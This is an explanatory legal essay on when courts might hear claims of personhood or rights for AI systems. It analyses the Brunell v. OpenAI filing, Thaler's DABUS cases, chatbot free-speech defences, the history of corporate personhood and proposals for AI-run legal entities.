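# When Will Courts Hear Claims of Legal Personhood or Rights for AI Systems?

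## What would count as litigating an AI system's personhood or rights?

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. Human beings, companies and states are legal persons, but AI systems are not. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that the law classes AI systems as objects everywhere it has addressed the matter, so when a chatbot or a self-driving car does harm, courts look for a responsible human being or company. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American law professor Lawrence Solum called the question of AI personhood "only theoretical", but people have since begun to put it to judges. Their requests vary a great deal, and any estimate of when courts will take up the question depends on which request is meant.

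### What a legal person holds

Lawyers divide legal persons into natural and juristic persons. A natural person is a human being, or a being that holds rights for the same reasons humans do. A juristic person is an entity, such as a company, to which the law gives legal capacity for practical reasons. A company can own property, sue, and go bankrupt without making its shareholders liable for its debts. Over time, American companies have also won some constitutional rights, including free speech.

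Under the traditional test of personhood, whoever holds rights or duties is a person, and everything else is a thing. Solum started from that definition but added that the bundle of rights and duties varies with the entity. Most legal persons can own property and can sue and be sued, but the other rights and duties of a human being and a company are rather different. The Helsinki legal theorist Visa Kurki developed this idea into a full theory in *Legal Personhood* (2023). On his account, personhood, like ownership, consists of many "incidents", and an entity can hold some of them without the rest.

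Some incidents are passive, meaning that even a newborn can have them: protection of life, liberty and body, the ability to own property, immunity from being owned, standing in court, and recognition as the victim of a crime. Active incidents require agency. They include making contracts without a representative and answering for crimes and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). Kurki compares an infant, Mari, with an adult, Solveig. Mari can own property, and a representative can sue in her name if someone hurts her, but unlike Solveig, she cannot sign a contract or be held criminally responsible.

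The bundle view accounts for cases that the short test handles badly. American law before the Civil War treated slaves as property for most purposes and as persons when it prosecuted them. Animal welfare laws plausibly give animals some rights, yet hardly anyone calls animals legal persons. Kurki concedes that the bundle view blurs the border of legal personhood, and some judges have preferred a sharp one. In a 2014 chimpanzee case, a New York appeals court held that a legal person must have both rights and duties, a test that infants would fail. Justice Jaffe, a New York trial judge, wrote the following year that the law sorts entities in an "all-or-nothing" fashion. A judge who thinks that way has reason to refuse even a modest request on behalf of an AI system, because granting one incident of legal personhood would seem to grant them all. On the bundle view, a court or legislature could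 let an AI system hold a bank account while leaving its owner free to delete the system.

### Who may sue

A claim can fail before a court reaches these questions. In American courts, a plaintiff needs standing, which means they must have suffered an injury that the court can remedy. A farmer has standing to sue a factory that poisoned her well, unlike a stranger who read about it in the newspaper. A litigant also ordinarily can't rely on somebody else's rights. The judge in Vermont Superior Court's *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026) used this rule to turn away a man who claimed to be guardian to four entities in OpenAI's software.

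A non-human plaintiff can sometimes get past this point. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a copyright suit in the name of Naruto, a macaque who had photographed himself with an unattended camera. According to the summary in Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the complaint met the constitutional requirement for standing because it alleged that the monkey owned the pictures and had suffered economic harm. Naruto still lost, because the court held that the Copyright Act gives animals no right to sue. An AI system would also have to meet the constitutional requirement and then show that a statute gives it the right to sue, which would depend on the wording of the statute its lawyers chose.

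Someone also has to represent the AI system in court. A next friend is someone whom a court allows to sue for a party who cannot sue for itself, as when a parent sues over a child's injury. Courts have required that the party be unable to litigate and that the next friend have some significant relationship with it, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2018) explained in a comment on the macaque's case. The second condition is difficult for AI systems because the party closest to the model is usually its developer, which would be the defendant, though a user may have talked with a chatbot every day for a year. A guardian, by contrast, is formally appointed, as when a court puts a relative in charge of the affairs of a man with dementia. A guardian *ad litem* is appointed for a single lawsuit.

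Two procedures will recur. Habeas corpus lets a prisoner petition a court to make the custodian, such as a prison warden, show a lawful ground for the detention. Advocates have tried it for chimpanzees, and a petition for an AI system would presumably name its developer as the custodian. A temporary restraining order is a short emergency order that forbids an act, such as demolishing a disputed building, until the court can hold a hearing. It is the obvious tool when a company announces that it will delete a model next week.

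### Rights for convenience and rights for the holder's own sake

Kurki's theory concerns what a legal person holds, and Alexander and colleagues ask why a legal person holds it. They separate fictional persons, the juristic persons described above, from non-fictional persons, who correspond to natural persons. ("Fictional" here comes from the Latin for "made" and does not mean imaginary.) Law creates fictional persons but recognises non-fictional ones. A legislature invents companies because they are useful, and a court can dissolve a company or look behind it to reach its owners: "What the law brings into being by decree, it can take away." A human being's right to life or freedom from slavery rests on what human beings are, so a state cannot cancel it when policy changes.

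Alexander and colleagues argue that a company-like status for AI systems cannot be "upgraded" to a grander one, as people often imagine, because the two statuses have different sources and follow different rules. They give the example of rivers. On their analysis, the legal person is an organisation of people with duties concerning the river, and the river itself remains an object. A company set up around an AI model would work the same way, with the model as an asset.

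This seems right as a point about legal categories but is weaker as a prediction, since a lawyer can cite the first status as a precedent for the second, and lawyers for animals and AI systems have good reason to try. The authors tentatively prefer to keep treating today's systems as objects and to recognise as non-fictional persons only some future systems with sufficiently human-like capabilities. They argue that the law would otherwise become incoherent, for instance when people try to marry their robots or leave them money, and do not appeal to AI welfare.

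Katherine Forrest, a former federal trial judge in New York, discusses these cases in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024). She expects courts to hear cases about harm done by AI first, using familiar rules on negligence and liability, and cases about protecting AI only later. The later cases will be harder for judges than for legislators, because a judge has a factual record in front of her and a party alleging current or imminent harm.

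In Forrest's sketch of the argument, those suing for the AI will present evidence that it is aware, that it can experience harm, and that its awareness matches or exceeds that of many humans. They will add that corporations, which exist only on paper, have more rights than any AI. The other side will reply that personhood is for persons, and that corporate personhood exists for economic efficiency. The AI's side will then point out that the law already protects animals from some cruelty. The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees equal protection of the laws to any "person", a word that courts have extended to companies. In her reading, *Dobbs*, the 2022 Supreme Court decision that ended the federal right to abortion, lets significant rights attach without any test of cognition, but also signals that the Court will resist extending equal protection to new groups.

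One weakness in Forrest's account is that she defines "sentience" for AI as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems together with awareness of oneself and one's place in the world. A system could meet that definition without feeling anything. But the arguments about harm and cruelty are strongest for a digital mind, meaning a computer system capable of subjective experience, and expert witnesses would disagree most about whether a system has that capacity. Forrest would give the AI the benefit of the doubt, but there is no reason to assume that most judges would.

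### Three kinds of case

Reports of "AI personhood" in court cover disputes that have little in common. Kurki distinguishes three contexts for AI personhood: the system's value in its own right, its role in commerce, and responsibility for harm. A slightly different division, by whose claim it is and what the claim is for, works better for following litigation.

The first type of claim is made for an AI's own interests. Typically, someone argues that an AI system has a right to a particular protection, such as not being deleted. The claimant needs a theory of why the system matters for its own sake, and any remedy would bind the developer.

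Claims for commercial capacity need no such theory. They are personhood claims because they assert that an AI system can hold rights or duties in its own name, but their grounds are practical. Solum described a program that gradually takes over the running of a trust, a fund that one party manages for another. At first the program assists a human trustee. Then people who set up trusts begin to insist that the trustee follow its investment advice, because human overrides tend to lose money. Finally, one of them leaves out the human to save the fee. None of these steps requires anyone to think the program is conscious. Solum asked whether the program could be the trustee, and took seriously the objection that it cannot pay compensation or suffer punishment when it breaches its duties. A suit that names an AI system as the defendant who should pay damages is also a claim of this kind, since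 it asserts that the system can bear duties and own something to pay with.

The remaining cases are claims by humans that depend on what an AI is. In 2019, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture that his software had generated, listing the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner (Sterne Kessler, *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*). The Copyright Office refused, the courts upheld the refusal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). If Thaler had won, he would have owned the copyright. Suits by families against chatbot companies also belong in this group. They may require a court to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech, but the parties on both sides are people and companies. These cases are not personhood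 claims, though their rulings can supply language for later ones. Counting them would make the litigation look much further along than it is.

### Five stages

Even with the third kind excluded, "a court hears the claim" can mean anything from a clerk accepting the filing to a change in the law, so it helps to distinguish five stages.

| Stage | What has to happen | What it mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
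| 1, filing | A court filing names an AI system as a party, or as the one whose rights are asserted | One motivated person |
| 2, ruling | A judge answers such a claim in writing | The court's calendar |
| 3, contested case | Lawyers for both sides brief and argue such a claim | Money, and a claim that survives long enough to need an answer |
| 4, appellate decision | An appeals court decides such a claim | A loser who appeals, and a dispute that is still alive |
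| 5, grant | A court recognises a right or legal capacity that an AI system holds in its own name | A change in the law, or in how judges read it |

Courts sometimes hear actions against objects, as in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), without treating the objects as having rights or duties. This form of action lets a court settle who owns a thing when the owner is absent or unknown. A government suit to seize a server and the model on it would therefore not count as stage 1, even if the case title named the model as the defendant.

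Stage 5 is also easy to misjudge. A Virginia statute gives delivery robots on the pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". The philosopher David Gunkel thinks this actually grants the robots rights. Kurki reads it as legislative shorthand for applying the same traffic rules, and notes that a driver who crushed a robot would presumably compensate its owner. Kurki's reading is more persuasive, and if it is right, a court that enforced the statute would not have reached stage 5.

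The stages also don't have to arrive in order. An appeals court can write one paragraph upholding the dismissal of a claim that no opposing lawyer ever answered, which would be stage 4 without stage 3. A trial judge could grant a right that an appeals court then takes away. Forrest expects claimants to ask for court orders more often than damages, which would leave the decision to a judge instead of a jury.

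An invented case shows how far apart the dates can lie. In March 2027 a company announces that it will delete Wren, a companion chatbot, at the end of the month. A user without a lawyer asks a court for a temporary restraining order as Wren's next friend, and stage 1 has happened. Two days later the judge refuses in three pages, because the user has no legal relationship with Wren. That is stage 2, and the company's lawyers have not yet written a word. (The real gap can be shorter still: the Vermont judge ruled on the day of filing.)

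In 2029 a foundation sues over a different model, with paid counsel and expert witnesses. The company moves to dismiss, both sides argue, and stage 3 arrives two years after the first filing. The judge dismisses the claim in 2030 and the foundation appeals. If the company has deleted the model in the meantime, the appeals court may declare the dispute moot, and stage 4 must wait for another case. Forrest foresees this danger for any technology that changes faster than litigation moves. If the model still exists, a decision might come in 2032. Thaler's much simpler claim took about seven years from application to final refusal, so this timetable is not slow. Stage 5 might follow in 2050, after a legislature has let AI systems hold property, or it might never come. Two forecasters who expect all of these events could still answer "2027" and "2050" if they count different stages.

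## Have such claims already reached a court?

At least one has. On 4 March 2026 Seth Brunell, who had no lawyer, asked a judge in Montpelier, Vermont, for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from changing its language model. He claimed to have identified four entities in the software, named Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, and said the coming changes would harm or destroy them. Judge Daniel Richardson denied all three of his motions at 6:09 that evening, before OpenAI had taken part in the case. The filing was stage 1 and the denial was stage 2.

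### The Vermont order

Brunell wanted the order *ex parte*, meaning before the other side could answer. Vermont's rules allow this only if sworn facts clearly show that the applicant will suffer immediate and irreparable injury in the meantime. The judge must also weigh the possible harm to the other parties, how likely the claim is to succeed, and the public interest. Richardson found a more basic problem, which was that Brunell had no legal relationship with the four "autonomous presences" for whom he said he was acting as guardian.

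Richardson set aside what he called the "substantial question" of whether Brunell's chat logs showed autonomous entities at all, but wrote that the motion still skipped "several ontological and legal steps". For Brunell to win, the entities had to be autonomous beings with free will, hold rights strong enough to override OpenAI's right to control its own software and business, and be capable of making Brunell their representative. The law also had to allow him to bring a claim for them. Expert witnesses might be able to testify about autonomy, but chat logs could not show that the entities' rights outrank OpenAI's, because that is a question of law.

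The representation step would be difficult even for a claimant with a good lawyer. Courts appoint guardians for persons, so anyone seeking to be guardian of an entity in a chatbot has to persuade a court that the entity is a person. The wording of the federal rules makes this harder. The rule on next friends covers minors and incompetent persons, and *Can Ai Sue in Federal Court?* points out that the Ninth Circuit read it as excluding animals in the macaque's case.

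Richardson then supposed that a court could "gloss over" all of these questions. Brunell still wasn't a licensed attorney, and his attempt to bring claims for "someone/something else" conflicted with the rule against relying on somebody else's rights. The decisions that Richardson quoted describe the rule as "prudential" and "self-imposed", meaning that judges adopted it for the good order of their courts and sometimes make exceptions. It may therefore be less of an obstacle to a later claimant with better credentials.

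That left the harm to Brunell himself. An injunction is meant for harm that money can't repair, and Richardson thought that Brunell's access to ChatGPT was a matter of contract. Brunell also claimed that the update would disrupt a stream of income, but he gave no evidence of what the income was, and damages can make up for lost income. The only loss that looked irreparable was the end of the four entities, which wasn't Brunell's loss, and other users will face the same problem. He had also complained of losing contact with the entities, and it isn't obvious that money can repair grief, but Richardson gave that point little attention. A later claimant could argue it more fully, though the claim would then be for the user's sake, not the AI's.

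Richardson, of the Vermont Superior Court, wrote that Brunell's claims required at least a hearing at which OpenAI could reply, and he said he would schedule one once Brunell had formally served the company with the papers. The court did not dismiss the suit or decide whether the entities existed or whether software can hold rights. News outlets do not seem to have reported any hearing or later ruling. Brunell may never have served OpenAI, in which case the suit would have stalled without a decision.

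The order has very little value as precedent. A trial judge wrote it within hours, without opposing argument, and it binds no other court. It is more useful as evidence that the early stages are quick and cheap, and they are probably getting cheaper. MIT Technology Review's *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) describes online communities that trade guides to suing with the help of AI. In Vermont, people without lawyers filed about 45 such cases a year until 2022, and over 1,100 in 2024. The article links that rise to immigration applicants in the federal court, not the state court that Brunell used, so the figure doesn't measure interest in AI rights. But it suggests how fast one type of claim can multiply once people share a template, and a template for guardians of chatbots would not be hard to write.

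### Other filings that come close

No other suit on an AI's behalf is known to have produced a written ruling. Such a ruling could easily have gone unnoticed, since trial courts publish few of their orders and most suits by people without lawyers never make the news. A supposed lawsuit by an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, would count as stage 1 at most, and Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* (2026) called it a stunt.

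Rebecca Trinidad, who also had no lawyer, had a grievance against OpenAI much like Brunell's but made a different kind of claim. In July 2025 she alleged that she had developed methods for "cultivating emergent identity and sovereign agency" in AI systems, that OpenAI had copied them, and that the company had deliberately disabled the "coherent persona" she had cultivated in ChatGPT. She sued for copyright infringement, trade secret theft, unfair business practices and unjust enrichment, all alleged wrongs to herself, and did not ask the court to protect the persona.

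The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed *Rebecca Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc., et al* with prejudice, so Trinidad cannot file the case again. She had not registered a copyright, and her methods were not secret because she had worked them out by typing them into OpenAI's own product. Her unfair practices claim failed because she had not shown how the alleged deception or the worsened service cost her money. The judge had no reason to ask what the persona was, and the case does not even count as stage 1.

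Unlike Brunell, though, Trinidad fully argued her case against OpenAI's lawyers and got a reasoned decision on each claim. Alleging her own injury was enough to make the company respond. A user who wants a court to look closely at the loss of a chatbot will probably do better to sue as a customer than as a guardian, and some lawyers who care about AI welfare may start with such suits. But a court can then resolve the whole case without discussing the AI.

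A company has come closer than Trinidad to asserting that an AI system is a legal person. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for the chatbot's advice. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, writes that the airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal was a little more cautious, writing that Air Canada was suggesting this "in effect". It called the suggestion remarkable, held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay.

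If the airline meant that the chatbot bore the duty, it made a personhood claim. The case still falls just outside stage 1, because nobody named the chatbot as a party or claimed that it had any rights. But it is a warning that the first people to argue seriously that an AI system has legal capacity may be defendants trying to shift the blame. Judges have good reason to be suspicious of them.

Courts have also dealt with litigants who used AI systems for work usually done by lawyers. In March 2025, New York appeals judges stopped an AI avatar from presenting a litigant's argument (Pierga, 2026, *GPT, Esquire*). According to a column on ArcaMax, lawyers for Bradley Heppner, a businessman facing fraud charges, argued that his exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot Claude about his defence strategy were as confidential as a conversation with counsel. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, rejected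 that argument in February 2026. Both disputes concerned what a human litigant may do with an AI system, and neither system was a party.

### Stephen Thaler's machines

The suits most often cited as rulings on AI personhood are Stephen Thaler's. Besides the copyright application for his software's picture, he applied in several countries for patents on a food container and a flashing light, and listed DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the inventor. PC Gamer's *Another middle finger to our robot overlords* reports that he wrote in the surname field of the American form that artificial intelligence had generated the invention, and that he swore the inventor's oath on the machine's behalf.

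| Claim | Outcome | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, United States | The Federal Circuit ruled against Thaler in August 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear him in April 2023 | The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which means a human being |
| Patents, Britain | The UK Supreme Court ruled against him in December 2023 | The Patents Act 1977 requires a natural person as inventor, and owning the machine gave Thaler no right to a patent |
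| Patents, Australia | A single judge ruled for him in July 2021, five appeal judges reversed that in April 2022, and the High Court refused to hear him in November 2022 | Under the Patents Act, the right to a patent has to begin with a human inventor |
| Patents, South Africa | The patent office granted a patent naming DABUS as inventor in July 2021 | The office checks that the paperwork is in order and does not examine the substance |
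| Copyright, United States | The D.C. Circuit ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear him in March 2026 | The Copyright Act requires a human author |

Thaler has said that he believes DABUS is sentient, but his arguments in these suits did not depend on its sentience. He sought both the patents and the copyright for himself, and in the English courts he did not contend that DABUS was a legal person. Even with a patent granted, DABUS could not have sold it or spent the royalties, and Thaler could still have switched the machine off.

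Thaler came closest to a personhood claim in the American patent case, when he filed a document in which DABUS supposedly assigned him all its rights as inventor. Only a holder of rights can assign them, so the document implied that DABUS had held some, if only for a moment. Thaler filed it to explain how the invention had become his, however, and the Federal Circuit did not need to examine it. The judges wrote that the statute's definition of an inventor settled the case, so they had no need to ponder metaphysical matters such as the rights, if any, of AI systems.

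The Australian judge who ruled for Thaler, Jonathan Beach, also began from the meaning of a word. He reasoned that "inventor" is an agent noun like "dishwasher" or "lawnmower", and that the agent can be a person or a thing. But he was clear that only a human or another legal person could own the patent, so DABUS could not. So even the one judicial victory, which was later overturned, was not a stage 5 grant. The South African patent wasn't one either. No court was involved, nobody decided whether a machine can be an inventor, and the patent belongs to Thaler.

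The cases firmly settled two narrow points. In the United States, Britain and Australia, an AI system cannot be the inventor named in a patent, and in the United States a work with no human author gets no copyright. These are readings of particular statutes, and a legislature could change the result by amending a definition. The U.S. Supreme Court's refusals to hear appeals add nothing to the law, because declining a case is not a ruling on whether the lower court was right. The copyright case left open how much a human has to contribute. Thaler had insisted that the machine was the sole author, and the D.C. Circuit held that he had waited too long to argue that he was the author himself.

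The copyright decision is the one lawyers are most likely to quote against a future personhood claim. The column excerpted on Slashdot stresses the Copyright Office's longstanding rule that a work "must owe its origin to a human being". In her opinion for the D.C. Circuit, Judge Patricia Millett also drew on the statute's structure. Copyright belongs first to the author, and a machine cannot own property. The term of protection usually depends on the author's lifespan, the author's family can inherit certain rights, and a transfer requires a signature. These provisions would make little sense if the author were a machine.

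Opponents of AI rights can quote plenty here, but much of the argument assumes what a personhood case would have to decide. Millett took it as given that machines cannot own property, as every court now would, and inferred that Congress did not have them in mind as authors. That part of her reasoning would no longer apply if a legislature let AI systems hold property. Thaler's cases are therefore good evidence that judges look for a definition, read it in its ordinary sense, and avoid the larger question if they can, but much weaker evidence of what a judge would do if she could not avoid it.

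### Free speech for chatbot output

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets users talk with invented characters. Her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself after months of talking with one. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing among other things that the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers what its chatbots produce. Bomboy (2025), in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, presented the question as whether chatbots have some of the same free speech rights as people.

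According to Schneier, Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. American law protects listeners whether or not the speaker has any rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Court based its decision on the addressees' rights, so it did not have to decide whether a foreign government has free speech rights in America. A chatbot company can use the same reasoning without claiming any rights for the chatbot.

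Companies can also claim the speech as their own. In the spring of 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI told a federal court in Colorado that every choice in building its chatbot, Grok, is an expressive act. On this theory, Grok is to xAI roughly what a newspaper is to its publisher. Both versions of the free speech defence work even if the chatbot is an object, so the Institute for Family Studies (2026) goes too far when it warns that such defences "imply something very close to AI personhood".

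Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss Garcia's main claims on 21 May 2025, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Some headlines went further than she did, such as TechSpot's *Judge rules AI chatbot in teen suicide case is not protected*, although the article itself quotes her as being "not prepared" to accept the company's position. She was ruling on an early motion and left room for the company to raise the argument again with more evidence. She also rejected its claim that the app was a service and therefore not subject to product liability law.

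The company never had to raise its free speech defence again, because it and Google, a co-defendant, settled with Garcia in January 2026, according to a Reuters report that Browning (2026) cites. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and it does not bind other judges. But it did show that a suit over a chatbot's words can survive a free speech defence at the outset, which will matter to other families who bring similar suits.

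We have learned less about the speech question from *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit by the parents of a sixteen-year-old who killed himself after confiding in ChatGPT. OpenAI listed the First Amendment among its defences in its November 2025 answer to the suit, but this only preserves the defence for a later ruling. It also argued that it offers ChatGPT "as is" and that the boy had got round its safeguards. Other courts may well rule on the speech question first, because similar suits are accumulating. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order on whether to coordinate such suits in California, lists at least five of them.

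None of these plaintiffs or defendants asked for anything on a chatbot's behalf. The families want compensation and safer products, and the companies want to avoid liability. A victory for the companies could still help someone who later claimed free speech for a model, because a court would have accepted that the model's output is speech, and the claimant could then ask who the speaker is. However, the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, because nobody who holds First Amendment rights is communicating anything when a model generates text (summarised in Quartz, 2026). If judges agree with him, free speech would be about the weakest rights claim that a model's lawyers could choose.

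OpenAI's defence in another case suggests how it would answer a claim like Brunell's. On the day Brunell filed in Vermont, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by encouraging a woman to reopen a settled disability claim. OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the suit. According to Mealey's *OpenAI* (2026), the company argued that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts likely outputs, not a person, and so cannot practise law or have the knowledge that some of Nippon's claims require. Schneier objects to this kind of argument because it lets a company treat output as speech when that helps the company and as the machine's own doing when someone is to blame. This is a reasonable complaint about accountability, but the legal positions are compatible. OpenAI can claim free speech for itself or its users and still tell a self-appointed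 guardian that there is nobody in the software to represent.

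## What does the history of corporate personhood predict?

American courts have been extending rights to companies for more than two hundred years, though nobody thinks companies are conscious. Forrest expects lawyers for AI systems to cite that history. It shows how an entity that exists only in law can gain rights one after another, and who pays for the lawsuits.

### Two centuries of cases

Georgia taxed the Savannah branch of the Bank of the United States, and when the bank refused to pay, state officials took silver from its vault. The bank sued one of them, Peter Deveaux, in federal court under a constitutional clause that lets those courts hear disputes between citizens of different states. In *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a company, an "invisible, intangible, and artificial being", is certainly not a citizen. But he based jurisdiction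 on the citizenship of the bank's members and let the suit proceed.

Ten years later, in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court protected a corporation against a state. New Hampshire had tried to take over Dartmouth College by rewriting the charter that had created it. Marshall held that the charter was a contract the state could not break. He also wrote that a corporation has only the properties its charter gives it, either expressly or as incidental to its existence.

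Companies won much broader protection through a fight over railroad taxes. California's 1879 constitution let most property owners, but not railroads, deduct mortgages from the taxable value of their property. The Southern Pacific refused to pay, arguing that the state was denying it the equal protection that the Fourteenth Amendment had guaranteed to every "person" since 1868. The first of these cases reached the Supreme Court in 1882. The railroad's lawyer, Roscoe Conkling, was a former senator who had helped draft the amendment. He told the justices that the drafters had chosen the word "person" with companies in mind, and produced an unpublished journal of their meetings as proof. In *We the Corporations* (2018), the law professor Adam Winkler concludes that the journal did not support Conkling's claim.

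That case ended without a decision. In the next one, *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), the Court ruled for the railroad on the narrow ground that the state had wrongly taxed its fences. But the official who published the Court's decisions added a note saying that the Chief Justice had announced before the argument that all the justices thought equal protection applied to companies. Although the note was not part of the ruling, Justice Stephen Field's opinions in 1888 and 1889 treated the question as closed, so companies gained one of their most valuable rights with almost no reasoning from the Supreme Court.

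Companies made heavy use of the Fourteenth Amendment. Winkler reports that between 1868 and 1912 the Supreme Court decided 28 Fourteenth Amendment cases about the rights of African Americans, whom the amendment was meant to protect, and 312 about the rights of companies. Companies lost many of these cases. The Court also gave them some rights but not others. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), for example, it protected companies from unreasonable searches but not from self-incrimination.

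Corporations won rights to political speech much later. *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) struck down a Massachusetts law that stopped companies from spending on most ballot measures, and *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) struck down the federal ban on their independent spending in elections. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), a chain of craft shops won a religious exemption from paying for certain contraceptives in its employees' health insurance, though the decision rested on a statute rather than the Constitution.

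| Case | Years since the previous one | What companies gained | What the litigant had at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deveaux*, 1809 | – | Access to federal courts, through their members | Seized silver |
| *Dartmouth College*, 1819 | 10 | Protection of their charters | Control of the college |
| *Santa Clara*, 1886 | 67 | Equal protection, by way of the added note | Railroad taxes |
| *Bellotti*, 1978 | 92 | Speech about ballot measures | A campaign against a proposed income tax |
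| *Citizens United*, 2010 | 32 | Independent spending in elections | Distribution of a political film |
| *Hobby Lobby*, 2014 | 4 | Religious exemptions for closely held companies | Penalties of up to about $475 million a year |

### Legal capacity came before rights

When the bank sued Deveaux, nobody doubted that it could own silver or bring a lawsuit, because Congress had granted it a charter in 1791. The parties disputed only which court should hear the case. The Southern Pacific's legal existence was also settled before it went to court over its taxes. Brunell, the Vermont claimant, had no such established legal status.

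Legal capacity also gave companies the means to litigate. A company can use its property to pay lawyers, and because it outlives its managers, it can lose one case and bring another. Corporate lawsuits are not always about property. Dartmouth's trustees sued to regain control of their college, and Citizens United, a non-profit, sued over a film it had made attacking Hillary Clinton. Both had money, capable lawyers and a specific grievance, and no chatbot's guardian has so far had all three.

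To estimate how long AI systems would need, it makes more sense to count from when a legislature creates a legal basis for their claims than to use the two centuries between *Deveaux* and *Citizens United*. The Bank of the United States reached the Supreme Court in *Deveaux* 18 years after its charter, and *Santa Clara* came 18 years after the Fourteenth Amendment. Two intervals can't establish a rate, and their match is surely a coincidence, but they suggest a delay of decades at most once a legal basis exists. No legislature has yet created one for AI systems.

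### The people behind the company

One objection to the analogy is that every company has human beings behind it, and judges relied on this when they extended rights to companies. Marshall looked to the citizenship of the bank's members. The majority in *Citizens United* described companies as associations of citizens, and Justice Samuel Alito wrote in *Hobby Lobby* that protecting the company's religious freedom protected the people who owned and ran it. In Winkler's account, companies often won by persuading the Court to look past the company to its members, while judges who insisted that the company was a separate person tended to limit its rights. These cases are therefore harder to cite in support of rights for an AI system, because a model has no members whose rights it could invoke.

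The human beings behind a corporation can be rather remote, though. Dartmouth College had no shareholders, its trustees could not pocket its money, and its original donors were mostly dead. Marshall let the corporation stand in for the donors' wishes. In *Bellotti*, the Court asked whether the First Amendment protects that kind of speech, rather than whether a company has speech rights. Character Technologies built on that idea when it defended itself against Megan Garcia's lawsuit. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) quotes the company's brief as saying that the amendment protects speech "regardless of source, including speech by non-human corporations". A judge who accepted this argument would not need to find a person behind the speech.

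A less familiar difference seems more damaging to the comparison with AI. The constitutional rights that companies won are mostly rights against governments. If a model won everything the Southern Pacific won, California could not single it out for an unfair tax, but its developer could still delete it, because the Fourteenth Amendment does not restrain private companies. The people who controlled the railroad's money also wanted it to have rights, whereas a model's developer would be paying to oppose the model in a suit over deletion. The corporate record therefore predicts well-funded litigation for rights that suit the owners of AI systems, such as protection for a chatbot's output, and very little for a right to continued existence.

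### Ehrett's argument from existing doctrine

John Ehrett, a lawyer who was once chief counsel to Senator Josh Hawley, thinks advocates could build a claim for AI personhood or rights from existing American case law. Because law develops by analogy, they could start from the rights of companies or from lawsuits over intelligent animals. In the simpler, corporate version, a company has free speech rights and its chatbot's output is the company's speech, so the chatbot shares in the company's protection. Ehrett calls this perhaps the cleanest path to "de facto AI personhood". He also expects claims for AI to have far more capital behind them than claims for chimpanzees did.

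Ehrett does not want the argument to succeed. In his view, rights such as free speech traditionally belonged to human beings because of their nature, and courts erred when they began treating rights as permissions a government may grant to anyone. Extending these rights to AI output would shield developers from product liability suits and entrench their political power. It is also unclear what the legal person would be. A chatbot is an interface to a model that runs across many data centres, so a court would have to decide whether the model or the interface had caused the harm, and then how to hold it accountable. He would treat AI systems as tools and apply ordinary product liability law.

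Ehrett is right to worry that developers could escape liability, but "de facto personhood" is the wrong name for what he describes, because the right would belong to the company, as in xAI's defence of Grok. The model's guardian could not use it against the company. Ehrett's further argument that AI systems predict words without comprehending them does little to defeat the corporate analogy, because companies don't comprehend anything either.

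His question about who the person would be is harder to answer for a model than for a company, which has a registered name, an address for legal papers and a bank account. So several people have proposed putting an AI system in charge of a legal entity, or making the system itself a legal entity.

### Europe's "electronic persons"

The European Parliament took up the second idea in a resolution of 16 February 2017. It asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The aim was to compensate victims when a robot behaved in a way nobody expected. A victim might then struggle to prove that any particular human was at fault, but a robot with its own legal status and funds could pay.

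Technologists and lawyers attacked the proposal in an open letter, which argued that legal personality was inappropriate for a robot under any model. Ehrett notes that the idea has not resurfaced in the Parliament's later resolutions. The Parliament went further and reversed itself in its October 2020 resolution on civil liability, which called for the law to make clear that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The idea had lasted less than four years and never reached a court. It offered little to people who did not already support it, because product liability and compulsory insurance could compensate victims without creating a new kind of legal person.

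### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in a series of works beginning in 2014 that American law may already allow an AI system to run a company on its own. He relied on the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners, called members, write most of its rules in an operating agreement.

In his method, a woman sets up an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain piece of software decides, and then resigns. The company can still own property, make contracts and sue, but has no human being in it. The software owns nothing and has no legal personhood, but it controls a company that is a legal person.

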